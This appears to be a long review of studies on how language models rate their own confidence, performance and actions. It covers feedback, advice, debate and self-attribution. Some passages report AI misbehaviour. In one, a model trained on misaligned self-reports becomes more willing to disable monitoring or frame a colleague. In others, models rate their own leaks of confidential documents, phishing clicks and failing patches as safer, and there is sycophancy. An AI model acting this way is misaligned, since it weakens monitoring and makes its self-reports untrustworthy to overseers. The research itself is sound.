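Tagade and colleagues took a GPT-4.1 model trained on unpopular artistic tastes, a dataset that also causes emergent misalignment, and gave it four different kinds of further training: correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions and practice at recognising its own summaries. Each reduced its average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03, although none of these datasets corrected the artistic tastes. Behaviour can therefore recover without data that contradict the original bad examples. Tagade and colleagues didn't ask these models how harmful they thought they were, but self-ratings taken after such a recovery would help to remove the confound in the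 Vaugrante study.

The researchers used self-reports as training data. When they mixed answers to questions about the model's own nature into the bad dataset, GPT-4.1 became less misaligned than when they mixed in the same proportion of ordinary harmless examples. They then collected self-reports from an already misaligned GPT-4.1 and trained a fresh copy on them. The copy became slightly more misaligned overall than the model trained directly on the bad data, mainly in scenarios that tested whether it would disable monitoring or frame a colleague. Training on self-reports from the original GPT-4.1 did not have this effect.

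These results suggest that a model which learns to describe itself differently may start to behave differently. Most discussions of self-ratings treat the rating only as an accurate or inaccurate reflection of behaviour. If self-descriptions can also change behaviour, the two could be correlated after retraining even if the model never monitored its behaviour. However, the experiment covers one model and one bad dataset, and the content of the self-reports may not be what changes the behaviour. Text from a misaligned model can pass on its traits through statistical patterns unrelated to the text's meaning, an effect known as subliminal learning. Tagade and colleagues acknowledge that this might account for the transfer.

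## Experiments that show a model its own results

Showing a model its own results, instead of retraining it, changes only the text in the prompt. These experiments therefore test the prompt version of the claim. If that version is right, a model's confidence should drop to roughly the level of its recent results after a run of failures.

### What models predict without a record

Barkan and colleagues found that the models they tested on Python tasks were overconfident, even though the prompt warned that a failure after a confident prediction would be "a very costly mistake". The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

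Some newer models underestimate themselves. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models what share of questions they would get right in each of 20 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Eleven guessed too low on average. Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points and GPT-5.5 by 6, while the small Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its own by 25. This differs from the Python result, perhaps partly because Barkan and colleagues asked models about one task at a time rather than a whole subject.

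The strangest rating came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 0.93 on the MMLU questions but underestimated itself by 0.68. When asked the same kind of question about ten categories of a harder exam, MMLU-Pro, it predicted an average of 0.86 and scored 0.86. The two answers probably don't reflect one stable estimate of its own ability, so a single rating made without a record of the model's results may be a poor baseline for measuring the record's effect.

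A model's stated confidence may also leave out some of what it can tell about its performance. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, gave 12 models 38 kinds of task, from coding to moral judgement. After each answer the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other qualities such as the effort the task took, their ability at it and how pleasant it was. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. The best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 0.07 to 0.10 in AUROC, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Choosing the best rating after seeing the results inflates that gain somewhat, but effort came out best often enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

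Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that effort ratings still predicted failure after they controlled for the length of the prompt and the answer. The ratings therefore seem to reflect more than the length of the answer, which the model can see when it rates itself. Larger models also reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the rating seems to depend on the model as well as on how hard the question looks. Effort and ability ratings were also of some practical use before a task. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28 per cent of a set of hard questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. When it could decline after considering its confidence, it got 35 per cent of the questions it answered right, and 42 per cent when it also considered effort and ability.

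Self-ratings generally beat chance, but there are exceptions. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that models from four open families gave higher confidence to answers they had made up than to answers they got right, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. A score of 0.3 is as far from chance as 0.7, so the ratings contained information about correctness, but a user who trusted them would do worse than one who ignored them. If seeing a record of its failures made such a model lower all its ratings, their order would still be wrong.

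### Nine paid contracts

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from their own successes and failures. They picked out 271 Python tasks that all their original models could solve and 193 that all of them failed, and built sequences of nine tasks from the two sets. There are 2⁹, or 512, possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine places, and they used every one of them. (They adjusted the sequences slightly for two models that came out later.)

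The experimenters offered the model each task as a contract, and the model stated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the code, and the experimenters told it whether the code had passed and how much money it had made so far. Correct code earned a dollar and incorrect code cost a dollar. All of this stayed in the context for the next contract. Since half of the tasks were solvable, a model that accepted everything would break even on average, while one with perfect self-knowledge would average 50 cents per contract offered.

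After eight contracts, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above one half. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became somewhat less confident and was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, which raised its profit. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more selective without getting better at distinguishing the contracts it would succeed at from those it would fail. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also made much more money by the end, again mostly by accepting fewer contracts.

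A small fall in confidence can cause a large fall in acceptance if the model is risk-averse. Suppose a model accepts a contract only when it puts its chance of success at 0.80 or higher. If its typical estimate falls from 0.82 to 0.78, it will go from accepting most contracts to declining most. Barkan and colleagues found that nearly all decisions fitted a threshold of this kind, which could vary with the money the model had made, and that every model's threshold was above 0.50.

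These results count against the simplest sceptical claim, that models just copy their recent success rate. A model that did so and accepted every contract would give an average estimate of 0.50, and no model's average fell that low. The prompt even encouraged overreaction, because it included the statement that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident". Sonnet may have become more cautious partly because of that statement, which also makes GPT-4.1's steadiness more surprising.

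It is hard to tell whether the models reacted too little, because a rating can be too high and still have moved by the right amount. Barkan and colleagues treat a rating above one half as overconfidence, which is correct as a comparison with the true success rate. But suppose a model starts at 0.80 with prior knowledge worth 20 tasks, accepts eight contracts and fails four. By the Bayesian standard, its rating should now be (16 + 4)/28, or 0.71, and it would be wrong to drop to 0.50. A fall to only 0.79 would be hard to justify, since it makes sense only if the prior is worth about 230 tasks, and it is hard to see how a model could be that sure of a starting estimate that is so far off.

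The experimenters revealed outcomes only for the contracts a model accepted, so a model that chose better than chance would see a pass rate above the overall 50 per cent. The models that had become more selective therefore had less reason to lower their ratings than if they had seen results for every contract.

The averages also can't rule out a recency effect. If a model gave a rating of 0.90 after every success and 0.70 after every failure, regardless of earlier results, its average over all the sequences would stay at about 0.80, just like that of a model that ignores its results. The experiment includes every order of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so comparing ratings after the same number of successes in different orders could distinguish the two models.

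Sonnet's pattern, in which feedback changes overall confidence but not the ability to tell good answers from bad, also appears in a different task. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether items had come from themselves or from an outside source, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Corrective feedback lowered the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 14 per cent. But once the analysis controlled for feedback and other conditions, confidence was not significantly related to whether a judgement was right.

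### Confidence during long tasks

In the third experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the models did not find out whether they had succeeded until the end. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models attempted about 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with up to 70 commands for each repair. After every command, they estimated their chance of fixing the problem. The only new information in a model's context was its own commands, their output and its earlier estimates.

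For most of the ten models, estimates did not improve as the model worked on a problem. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence at first rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, which made them better at telling successes from failures. Later it also rose slowly on repairs that would fail, until they were worse at telling the two apart than at the start. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

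If a model's confidence ratings are well calibrated at every stage of its repairs, their average will stay equal to the share of repairs it eventually completes. Its confidence can rise on the promising repairs, but it must fall on the others by enough to cancel the increase. If the model could foresee that its confidence would rise, it should raise it immediately. An average that starts above the share of repairs completed and then climbs is therefore moving further from the correct value.

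This fits the sceptical claim better than the contract experiment does. The latest text looked like progress, and the ratings went up whether or not the repair would work. Together, the two experiments suggest that Sonnet models become a little less confident when told they have failed and more confident when told nothing. The long tasks don't show why the ratings rose, though. A model could be responding to its own optimistic comments or to commands that ran without an error. It could also be starting from its previous estimate and adding a little each time.

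### A game that scores confidence

The contract experiment told models whether their code worked, but not how good their confidence ratings were. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave feedback on the ratings too, by having four models play a credence calibration game. In each round the model answered a question with four options and stated its confidence *c*, and the researchers scored it as follows:

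points if right = 30 × log₂(4*c*)

points if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3)

An answer given at 25 per cent confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90 per cent confidence, a right answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99 per cent, the gain is 60 and the loss is 187. Under this rule, a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, it scores about 13 points per question by always claiming 90 per cent confidence and about 19 by claiming 70 per cent.

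After 50 rounds, the researchers wrote out a record of the whole game as text. It listed the model's answer and confidence for each round, the right answer, the score, the running accuracy and average confidence, and a label such as "overconfident". They then put the record in front of new questions on academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics.

The full method cut calibration error from 0.311 to 0.130, mostly because Fang and colleagues also told the models to think step by step. That instruction alone brought the error down to 0.166, largely because the models got many more answers right. The record alone reduced it only to 0.279. It lowered the error slightly for all four models, while AUROC rose for two of them and fell for the other two. Llama 3.1 8B started with the largest error, 0.534, and still had an error of 0.474 after reading 50 rounds of its own scored mistakes.

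A small reaction may have been justified here, although this one again looks too small. The game used questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Poor results on trick questions are some evidence about a model's confidence in general, but not necessarily much evidence about how it will do on school mathematics, so the model should give the record less weight.

The record also combined a list of results with a verdict on them, so a model might have counted its failures, or it might just have become more modest after reading the word "overconfident". Fang and colleagues suggest that rounds with heavy losses work as "salient anchors" for later ratings, which is close to the sceptical view that self-assessments follow the last information shown. Since every model read a true record of its own game, the experiment can't show whether a false record would have had the same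 effect.

### Copying a summary and adding up a history

Yin and colleagues separated the summary from the list of results. They recorded 50 sessions of 50 MMLU questions for each of 18 models. After each answer, another language model replied as a simulated user who knew three of the 20 subjects well. The user was supposed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones on those subjects, but mostly made polite remarks or asked follow-up questions on the others. For instance, when Qwen-Plus wrongly answered a question about how many Americans value a free press, the user thanked it for the information.

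The researchers then compared estimates of how many answers had been right in each subject. They arranged these estimates in five levels, according to the information available:

| Level | Information | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A fixed rule of 0.5 for every subject |
| 1 | Names of the subjects only | The model |
| 2 | Shortened questions and user replies | The model, or a statistical program |
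| 3 | The verified result of every answer | A program that counts them |
| 4 | The true share correct in each subject | The model |

The score for each set of estimates is one minus their average distance from the true shares of correct answers. Suppose a model got 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of its answers right in three subjects and estimated 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6. The errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.2, so the score is 0.80. A model that estimated 0.6 for every subject would also score 0.80, although no one could tell from its estimates which subjects it is weak in.

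At level 4, all 18 models repeated the supplied figures without a mistake. At level 2 the models had to work from the history of questions and replies, and 15 of the 18 scored worse than they had at level 1 with no history at all. Some examples, with a simple statistical program for comparison:

| Model | Share of answers right | 0.5 for every subject | Model without history | Model with history | Program using one average |
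|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.958 | 0.542 | 0.904 | 0.568 | 0.774 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.928 | 0.570 | 0.858 | 0.844 | 0.800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.904 | 0.582 | 0.742 | 0.706 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.577 | 0.736 | 0.734 | 0.549 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.907 | 0.589 | 0.719 | 0.821 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.928 | 0.562 | 0.316 | 0.414 | 0.780 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.606 | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.732 | 0.715 |

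The program in the last column searched the user's replies for clear approval or disapproval, averaged the verdicts and assigned that average to every subject. It beat the model's own reading of the history for 12 of the 18 models.

GLM-5's estimates of its own accuracy fell the most. Without a history, it underestimated itself by only 0.03, so its average estimate was about 0.92. With a history in which it had answered almost everything correctly, its average error was 0.43. Because GLM-5 is right 96 per cent of the time, it has almost no room to overestimate itself, so nearly all of that error must be underestimation. Its average estimate must therefore have dropped to between 0.53 and 0.61.

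The history gave little reason for such a change. Under the researchers' main rules for interpreting the replies, the user gave a clear verdict on only 5 to 16 per cent of a model's answers. Looser rules raised this to between 18 and 36 per cent. In most subjects, a model saw questions followed by small talk, so it would have been sensible to rely on its prior estimate. GLM-5 may have treated the absence of praise as a sign of failure. Or it may have given an estimate near 0.5 wherever it found no verdict, because it interpreted the prompt's instruction to use the history as meaning only the history.

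Weak models could not score very highly by guessing, because each session had only two or three questions per subject. A model that knows 60 per cent of a subject will often get both or neither of two questions right, and no estimate made beforehand can predict which. This makes it unsafe to compare scores between models. Comparing the same model with and without a history is still sound, since both estimates are measured against the same targets.

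Yin and colleagues also ran a cleaner test in which they controlled the verdicts directly. Three models received verdicts on 398 of their own answers, about 20 per subject. In one condition every verdict was correct, and in another the researchers reversed 30 per cent of them at random:

| Model | All verdicts correct: model | All verdicts correct: plain count | 30% reversed: model | 30% reversed: plain count |
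|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.715 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.760 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.886 | 0.874 |

The two large models could clearly add up a long list of results when the list was complete and explicit. GPT-5.5 then did almost exactly as badly as a program that counts the verdicts and treats them all as correct. Its score was within 0.03 of that program's in all ten conditions, which varied the kind of error and the share of answers with a verdict.

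Wrong verdicts lowered GPT-5.5's score sharply but left Qwen2.5-7B with a higher score than before, mostly because random reversals move every model's apparent success rate towards one half, which changes the best models' rates most. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of the verdicts are reversed, its apparent success rate falls to 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.68. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the apparent rate falls only to 0.54, because reversals of wrong answers offset many of the reversals of right ones. Qwen2.5-7B also added up the correct verdicts badly, and the reversed ones may have happened to offset its mistakes. Each condition used only one set of reversed verdicts, so Qwen2.5-7B's rise of 0.05 doesn't mean much.

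GPT-5.5 had some reason to doubt the verdicts it was shown. Without a history, it expected to get about 87 per cent of MMLU questions right, whereas the reversed verdicts would have put it nearer 70. If its prior expectation carried as much weight as 20 questions in each subject, the best estimate would have been about halfway between the two figures. A model that knew the error rate could have worked out from a marked score of 68 per cent that its true score was 95 per cent. But the benchmark's prompt for reading a history includes no warning that feedback may be wrong, and counting the verdicts is reasonable for a model that has no particular reason to doubt them.

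GPT-5.5's self-assessments readily followed the verdicts it was shown, which seems to contradict the contract experiment, where GPT-4.1's self-assessments resisted change. But the two studies asked different questions as well as using different models. Barkan and colleagues asked how likely the model was to solve the next task, which also depends on its general ability. Yin and colleagues asked what share of the answers in a past session had been right, and the record is the best evidence of that. A model can report its record accurately and still not use it to predict what it will do next. The two studies may therefore have measured different things, and neither asked the same model both questions about the same results.

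A short record is of limited use for prediction, even if it is accurate. In a separate test, Yin and colleagues used the first four answers in each subject to predict accuracy on the next four, for six versions of Qwen. For four of the six versions, a program that made a separate prediction for each subject did no better than one that used the model's overall accuracy. Four results in a subject are too few to outweigh everything else known about the model. So a model that gets four physics questions wrong and doesn't conclude that it is very bad at physics is not necessarily failing to learn.

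These experiments support a distinction between repeating a summary and combining individual results with an existing opinion. Every model could repeat a stated success rate, including small ones such as Mistral 7B, but this requires no judgement about evidence. When models had to combine results with an existing opinion, they adjusted too little or too much. In the contract experiment, some hardly changed their estimates after repeated failures, while in the LADDER sessions GLM-5 abandoned a good estimate because of some small talk. The best recent models can count a complete list of results, so they have less trouble adding up the results than deciding how much weight to give them relative to what they knew before.

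For the sceptical claim, this means that the form of the latest information may matter more than its recency. A model might copy a stated pass rate but hardly react to a list of results. The evidence for copying is thin, though. The LADDER prompt told the models to report the supplied figures "exactly", so their perfect scores show that they can follow an instruction, not that they would adopt the figures as their own opinion. The figures were also true, so a model that copies blindly and a model that recognises good evidence would both have scored 1.000. To separate the two, a researcher would have to supply false scores and ask for an honest self-rating. No published experiment seems to have done this with a model's own test results.

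## Experiments with advice, criticism and the model's own earlier answers

In ordinary use, the newest text in a conversation is more often someone's disagreement with the model's earlier answer than a test report. If self-ratings follow the latest information, as the prompt version of the claim holds, the disagreement should affect them more than the earlier answer does.

### A second opinion of stated accuracy

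Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. After the model answered, a second message described a fictitious adviser, supposedly another language model trained on the same data. The message gave the adviser's accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and its answer, which agreed with the model's, contradicted it, or was replaced with "xx". The experimenters made up both the accuracy and the answers. The model could then change its answer.

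In half of the conditions the model's first answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half the experimenters overwrote it with "xx". Three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy brought the number of conditions to 36. Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google and the main subject of the study, answered 2,000 questions in each.

The ratings were log-probability confidence, which the researchers rescaled using 40,000 other questions to match the model's success rate as closely as possible. Kumaran did not study verbal confidence until 2026.

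Hiding the model's first answer isolates the effect of seeing it. People remember which answer they picked, so psychologists can't find out how they would have taken the advice without that commitment. A language model's only record of its answer is the text of the conversation. When experimenters overwrite the letter, the model loses that record, but they still know what it chose and how confident it was. The question, the advice and the weights are the same in both versions, so any systematic difference between them comes from seeing the first answer. That answer gives the model no new evidence, because the same weights produced it from the same question, with no written reasoning to look back at.

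Averaged over all three kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when that answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0 per cent of the time if its own answer was hidden and 39.2 per cent if it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser agreed or the adviser's answer was blank. When its own answer was hidden and the adviser's was blank, it still switched about one time in eight, because of random sampling and small changes in the prompt. So Gemma usually followed new, conflicting information only when it couldn't see its earlier answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this effect of seeing the earlier answer a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option for having chosen it.

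### How much the advice was worth

Bayes' rule gives the justified reaction to each piece of advice. Suppose the model picks b with a confidence of 0.75, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time says a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.30. If a is correct, the adviser is right, which has a probability of 0.70. The justified confidence in b is therefore

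(0.30 × 0.75) / (0.30 × 0.75 + 0.70 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.400 = 0.56.

The model should stay with b but become much less sure of it. If the adviser had said b, the same calculation would give 0.525/0.600, or 0.88.

When Gemma's answer was hidden, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's after opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far after agreeing advice. If those averages held in this example, opposing advice would lower Gemma's confidence in b to 0.27 instead of 0.56, and it would switch answers. Agreeing advice would raise its confidence to 0.89, almost exactly the correct level. Gemma would be treating the same adviser as 89 per cent accurate when it disagreed and 72 per cent accurate when it agreed. When the answer was visible, Gemma still gave opposing advice twice the proper weight, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer.

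The ratios need some caution. The researchers calculated them trial by trial, and where Bayes' rule calls for almost no change, even a small movement gives a huge ratio. Agreement also has less room to be overweighted. Starting from 0.75, the ideal rise of 0.125 can at most double before confidence reaches 1, whereas the ideal fall of 0.19 can quadruple before it reaches 0. A sturdier measure is the average gap between the model's final confidence in its first answer and the ideal figure:

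| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Hidden | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Blank | Visible | +0.21 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Agrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.30 | −0.34 | −0.31 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +0.09 | +0.01 | −0.25 |

Positive figures mean too much confidence in the first answer. Just seeing that answer left all three models overconfident. When the answer was hidden, disagreement left their confidence about 0.3 too low. GPT-4o's confidence was already 0.15 too low after blank advice, so part of its shortfall probably isn't a reaction to disagreement.

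When Gemma 3 27B could see its own answer and the adviser disagreed, it gave too much weight to both its answer and the objection. These errors pulled in opposite directions, so the model ended up within 0.01 of the ideal on average. This condition is the most like an ordinary conversation, and a researcher who tested only this one might have concluded that the model recalibrates almost perfectly.

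The clearest evidence for the sceptical claim comes from the least accurate adviser, which was right 50 per cent of the time. On a two-choice question that is no better than chance, so an ideal rater would ignore the advice. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its initial answer, it switched more often than not whenever its initial confidence was below 0.77. Advice that carried no information therefore influenced the model strongly, which is anchoring in the wide sense. With advisers that were 60 and 70 per cent accurate, the model usually switched when its confidence was below 0.92 and 0.96 respectively, whereas an ideal rater would switch only below 0.60 and 0.70.

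But the advice also had more influence when the stated accuracy was higher, so the model took some account of its quality. The model may also have treated being given the advice at all as a sign that it was useful, since people outside experiments seldom quote an adviser they know to be useless.

Recency doesn't explain why disagreement had more influence than agreement. Both kinds of advice came last, in nearly identical wording, so a model that favoured whatever came last would have overweighted both. Kumaran and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever a user or another agent says. As they define it, sycophancy would exaggerate the effect of agreement as well as disagreement. They still suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential to contradiction, but they didn't test a model without such training.

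### Whether the answer is the model's own

The bias towards a visible answer could be simple copying. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task that the model always gets right, picking the even number from a pair, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed its answer 74.5 per cent of the time when it was shown the planted answer and 8.8 per cent of the time when it was shown its real one, so its answers still depended on the question. But an even number is easy to check, so the result doesn't rule out copying on questions where the model's confidence is low.

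A second possibility is that text in the prompt has more influence than knowledge stored in the weights. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 invented cities, which had random names, and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of hidden cases and 17.2 per cent of visible ones. The gap was much the same as before, even though everything the model needed was now in the prompt.

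In the most informative control, the experimenters showed the model the first answer but attributed it to another model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model changed the answer 33.2 per cent of the time when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden. An ideal rater would do roughly the reverse, because another model's answer is a second opinion that deserves some weight, even if its exact accuracy is unknown, whereas the rater's own answer adds nothing it couldn't work out again from the question. A rater that anchored on any displayed answer would have treated the two alike. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency "rather than mere anchoring to any prior response".

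Models differed in how strongly they kept to their own answers when criticised. When the advice was blank, GPT-4o changed its answer only 0.7 per cent of the time if the answer was visible, against 35.2 per cent if it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, GPT-4o mostly followed the newest information, whether or not it could see its own answer, switching in 83.8 per cent of visible cases and 87.9 per cent of hidden ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, behaved more like Gemma, switching in 36.2 per cent of visible cases and 81.8 per cent of hidden ones. The researchers could test o1-preview on only 150 questions per condition and had no access to its answer probabilities. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters didn't follow the advice at all.

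These models are all old by late 2026 standards, so the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones. The pattern extends beyond questions about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-choice factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its first answer. Without refitting, the statistical model also predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of mind on school mathematics.

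### Debates that both sides expect to win

Disagreement seems to have the opposite effect when the model has to argue back before it rates itself, as in a debate, instead of only being shown an adviser's opinion. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The motions were about policy, such as whether the G20 countries should share a single carbon market. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, it placed a private bet from 0 to 100, which the researchers treated as its stated chance of winning.

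The models wrote their openings before seeing any opposing argument and rated their chances of winning at 72.9 per cent on average, compared with about 65 per cent for college debaters in an earlier study. The models' average rose to 77.7 per cent after the rebuttals and 83.3 per cent after the closing speeches. In 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides ended up rating their chances above 75 per cent.

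Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' true chances must add up to 100 per cent. Over many debates, well-calibrated debaters must therefore give themselves an average rating of 50 after every round, whatever they have read, so a final average of 83.3 is 33 points too high. For the same reason, Prasad and Nguyen call it a logical impossibility for both sides to claim 75 or more. That is slightly too strong for a single debate, because each model rates itself just after writing a speech that the other hasn't read, and two well-calibrated raters with different information can both be optimistic.

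This argument doesn't depend on knowing who won each debate, which is uncertain. Prasad and Nguyen tried a jury of six AI judges, but the judges were unanimous in only 38 per cent of debates and gave the opposing side 72 per cent of the victories. The researchers couldn't explain this imbalance.

They also had each model debate a copy of itself, under several sets of instructions:

| Opponent and instructions | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing |
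|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| A copy, described as equally good | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| A copy, described as a highly skilled debater | 63.9 | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| A copy, with a request to consider why the opponent could win | 67.0 | 68.2 | 70.1 |

Models shown the figure of 50 per cent gave an average opening bet of exactly 50, though some bet well above or below it. A warning that the opponent was highly skilled ought to have lowered the opening bet but hardly changed it. The 50 per cent figure was good evidence, so adopting it was justified, but the later drift to 57 was not justified.

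Rising confidence is consistent with the sceptical claim, even though the newest information from outside was an attack on the model's case. The last text in the context was the speech the model had just written itself. Its template required a section headed "Why We Win" in the rebuttal and, in the closing speech, an explanation of why any lost points didn't matter. At the later bets, the model had also read one more of its own speeches than of its opponent's. A rater that followed the most recent text would therefore have become more confident too, much like the Claude Sonnet models that grew more overconfident during long software repairs.

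The last row of the table supports this reading. When models were prompted to consider how they might lose as well as win, their confidence rose by 3 points instead of 11. The instruction might have worked by making them think about their weaknesses, or by suggesting that the experimenters wanted lower ratings.

The bets are also an imperfect measure of confidence. Prasad and Nguyen told a model they used to check the bets that the winner collected both sides' stakes. Unlike the scoring rule in Fang and colleagues' calibration game, this payout doesn't reward a player for stating its true chance. One model reasoned that it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". Strategic betting probably explains little of the main result, since the checking model found bets above the debater's privately written confidence in only 3 per cent of cases when different models debated.

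The debates and the latitude questions may differ because disagreement means different things in each. An adviser's disagreement is evidence that the model's answer is wrong, but a debating opponent disagrees because it was assigned the other side, so only the quality of its arguments should matter. A debater whose confidence doesn't fall after hearing the other side therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake. The debaters as a group were still overconfident, because their average confidence started too high and kept rising.

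### Elaboration without an opponent

If a model's own speeches raise its confidence, its explanations might too, even when nobody disagrees. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 a question and then four neutral follow-ups, such as a request for more detail. Between the first and last turns, Claude's confidence fell by 0.032 on average, while GPT-5.2's rose by 0.007 and Gemini's by 0.001. Each average covers 15 questions, and almost all of Claude's fall came from five open-ended ones.

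The study's larger claim is that building on earlier answers stops models from becoming better calibrated. That claim depends on a control in which each model answered the same question in five separate conversations. In the control, Gemini's calibration error fell from 0.327 in the first run to 0.005 in the second and stayed near zero, and the other two models' errors also dropped steeply after the first run. Harshavardhan describes this as natural improvement through re-exposure. But nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, so the models can't have learned from earlier runs, and a measurement fault is much more likely.

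The size of the error suggests that the scoring may be at fault. Five of the 15 questions were open-ended, with no single correct answer, yet the study scored them as right or wrong. A model that is nearly certain of every answer will have a calibration error of about 0.33 if the five open-ended answers count as wrong and the other ten as right, but about zero if all 15 count as right. A change in how the open-ended answers were scored could therefore produce the whole apparent improvement.

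Another problem is that the confidence question appears only once per conversation in the published method, although measuring drift requires ratings at the beginning and end. The test statistics for Gemini's drift also differ between the abstract and the results. The study provides very little evidence for or against the idea that models anchor on their own explanations.

### Rating an action as one's own

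To study the effect of a model's own output more cleanly, researchers can keep that output fixed and change where it appears. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each labeled as the user's or the assistant's. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini/Gemma families rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes, clicks and emails. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other formats, it appeared in the assistant's turn, and the model rated it either in the same reply or after a follow-up question.

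Models rated the same action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own, though not every model did so in every setting. In a simulated office where the assistant leaked confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak's risk at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the same leak was in its own turn. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

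*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, which appears to be an earlier abstract from the same project, reports that the effect extends to actions the models didn't choose. After the experimenters forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20 per cent less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

The bias also makes ratings worse at separating good work from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own software patches in a new conversation, its ratings distinguished patches that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated it in the same reply. Scores rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. Feedback on results, as in the experiments with paid contracts, mostly changed the overall level of confidence and not how well it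 separated successes from failures, whereas ownership changed both.

Neither recency nor position in the conversation can explain this by itself. The patch came shortly before the rating in every format, and if anything it was slightly more recent in the baseline, which had no follow-up question in between. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's patch in the assistant's turn, the effect was usually much weaker and often disappeared. The models apparently distinguish their own patches from another model's, but the study doesn't identify how.

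A multiple-choice test also counts against simple anchoring. The models rated every option, picked one, and rated them all again. Khullar and colleagues report that the models specifically raised their rating of the option they had picked themselves. If displaying an option as the chosen one were enough to raise its rating, this should have happened for any option displayed that way.

When the patch was in the user's turn, telling the models that they or another model had written it made surprisingly little difference, usually changing the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. This seems to conflict with the latitude experiment, in which the bias disappeared once the experimenters credited the answer to somebody else. But Kumaran and colleagues attributed to somebody else an answer that the model would otherwise have taken as its own, while Khullar and colleagues told models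 that they had written text that looked like the user's, so a label may be able to remove the bias even if it can't create it.

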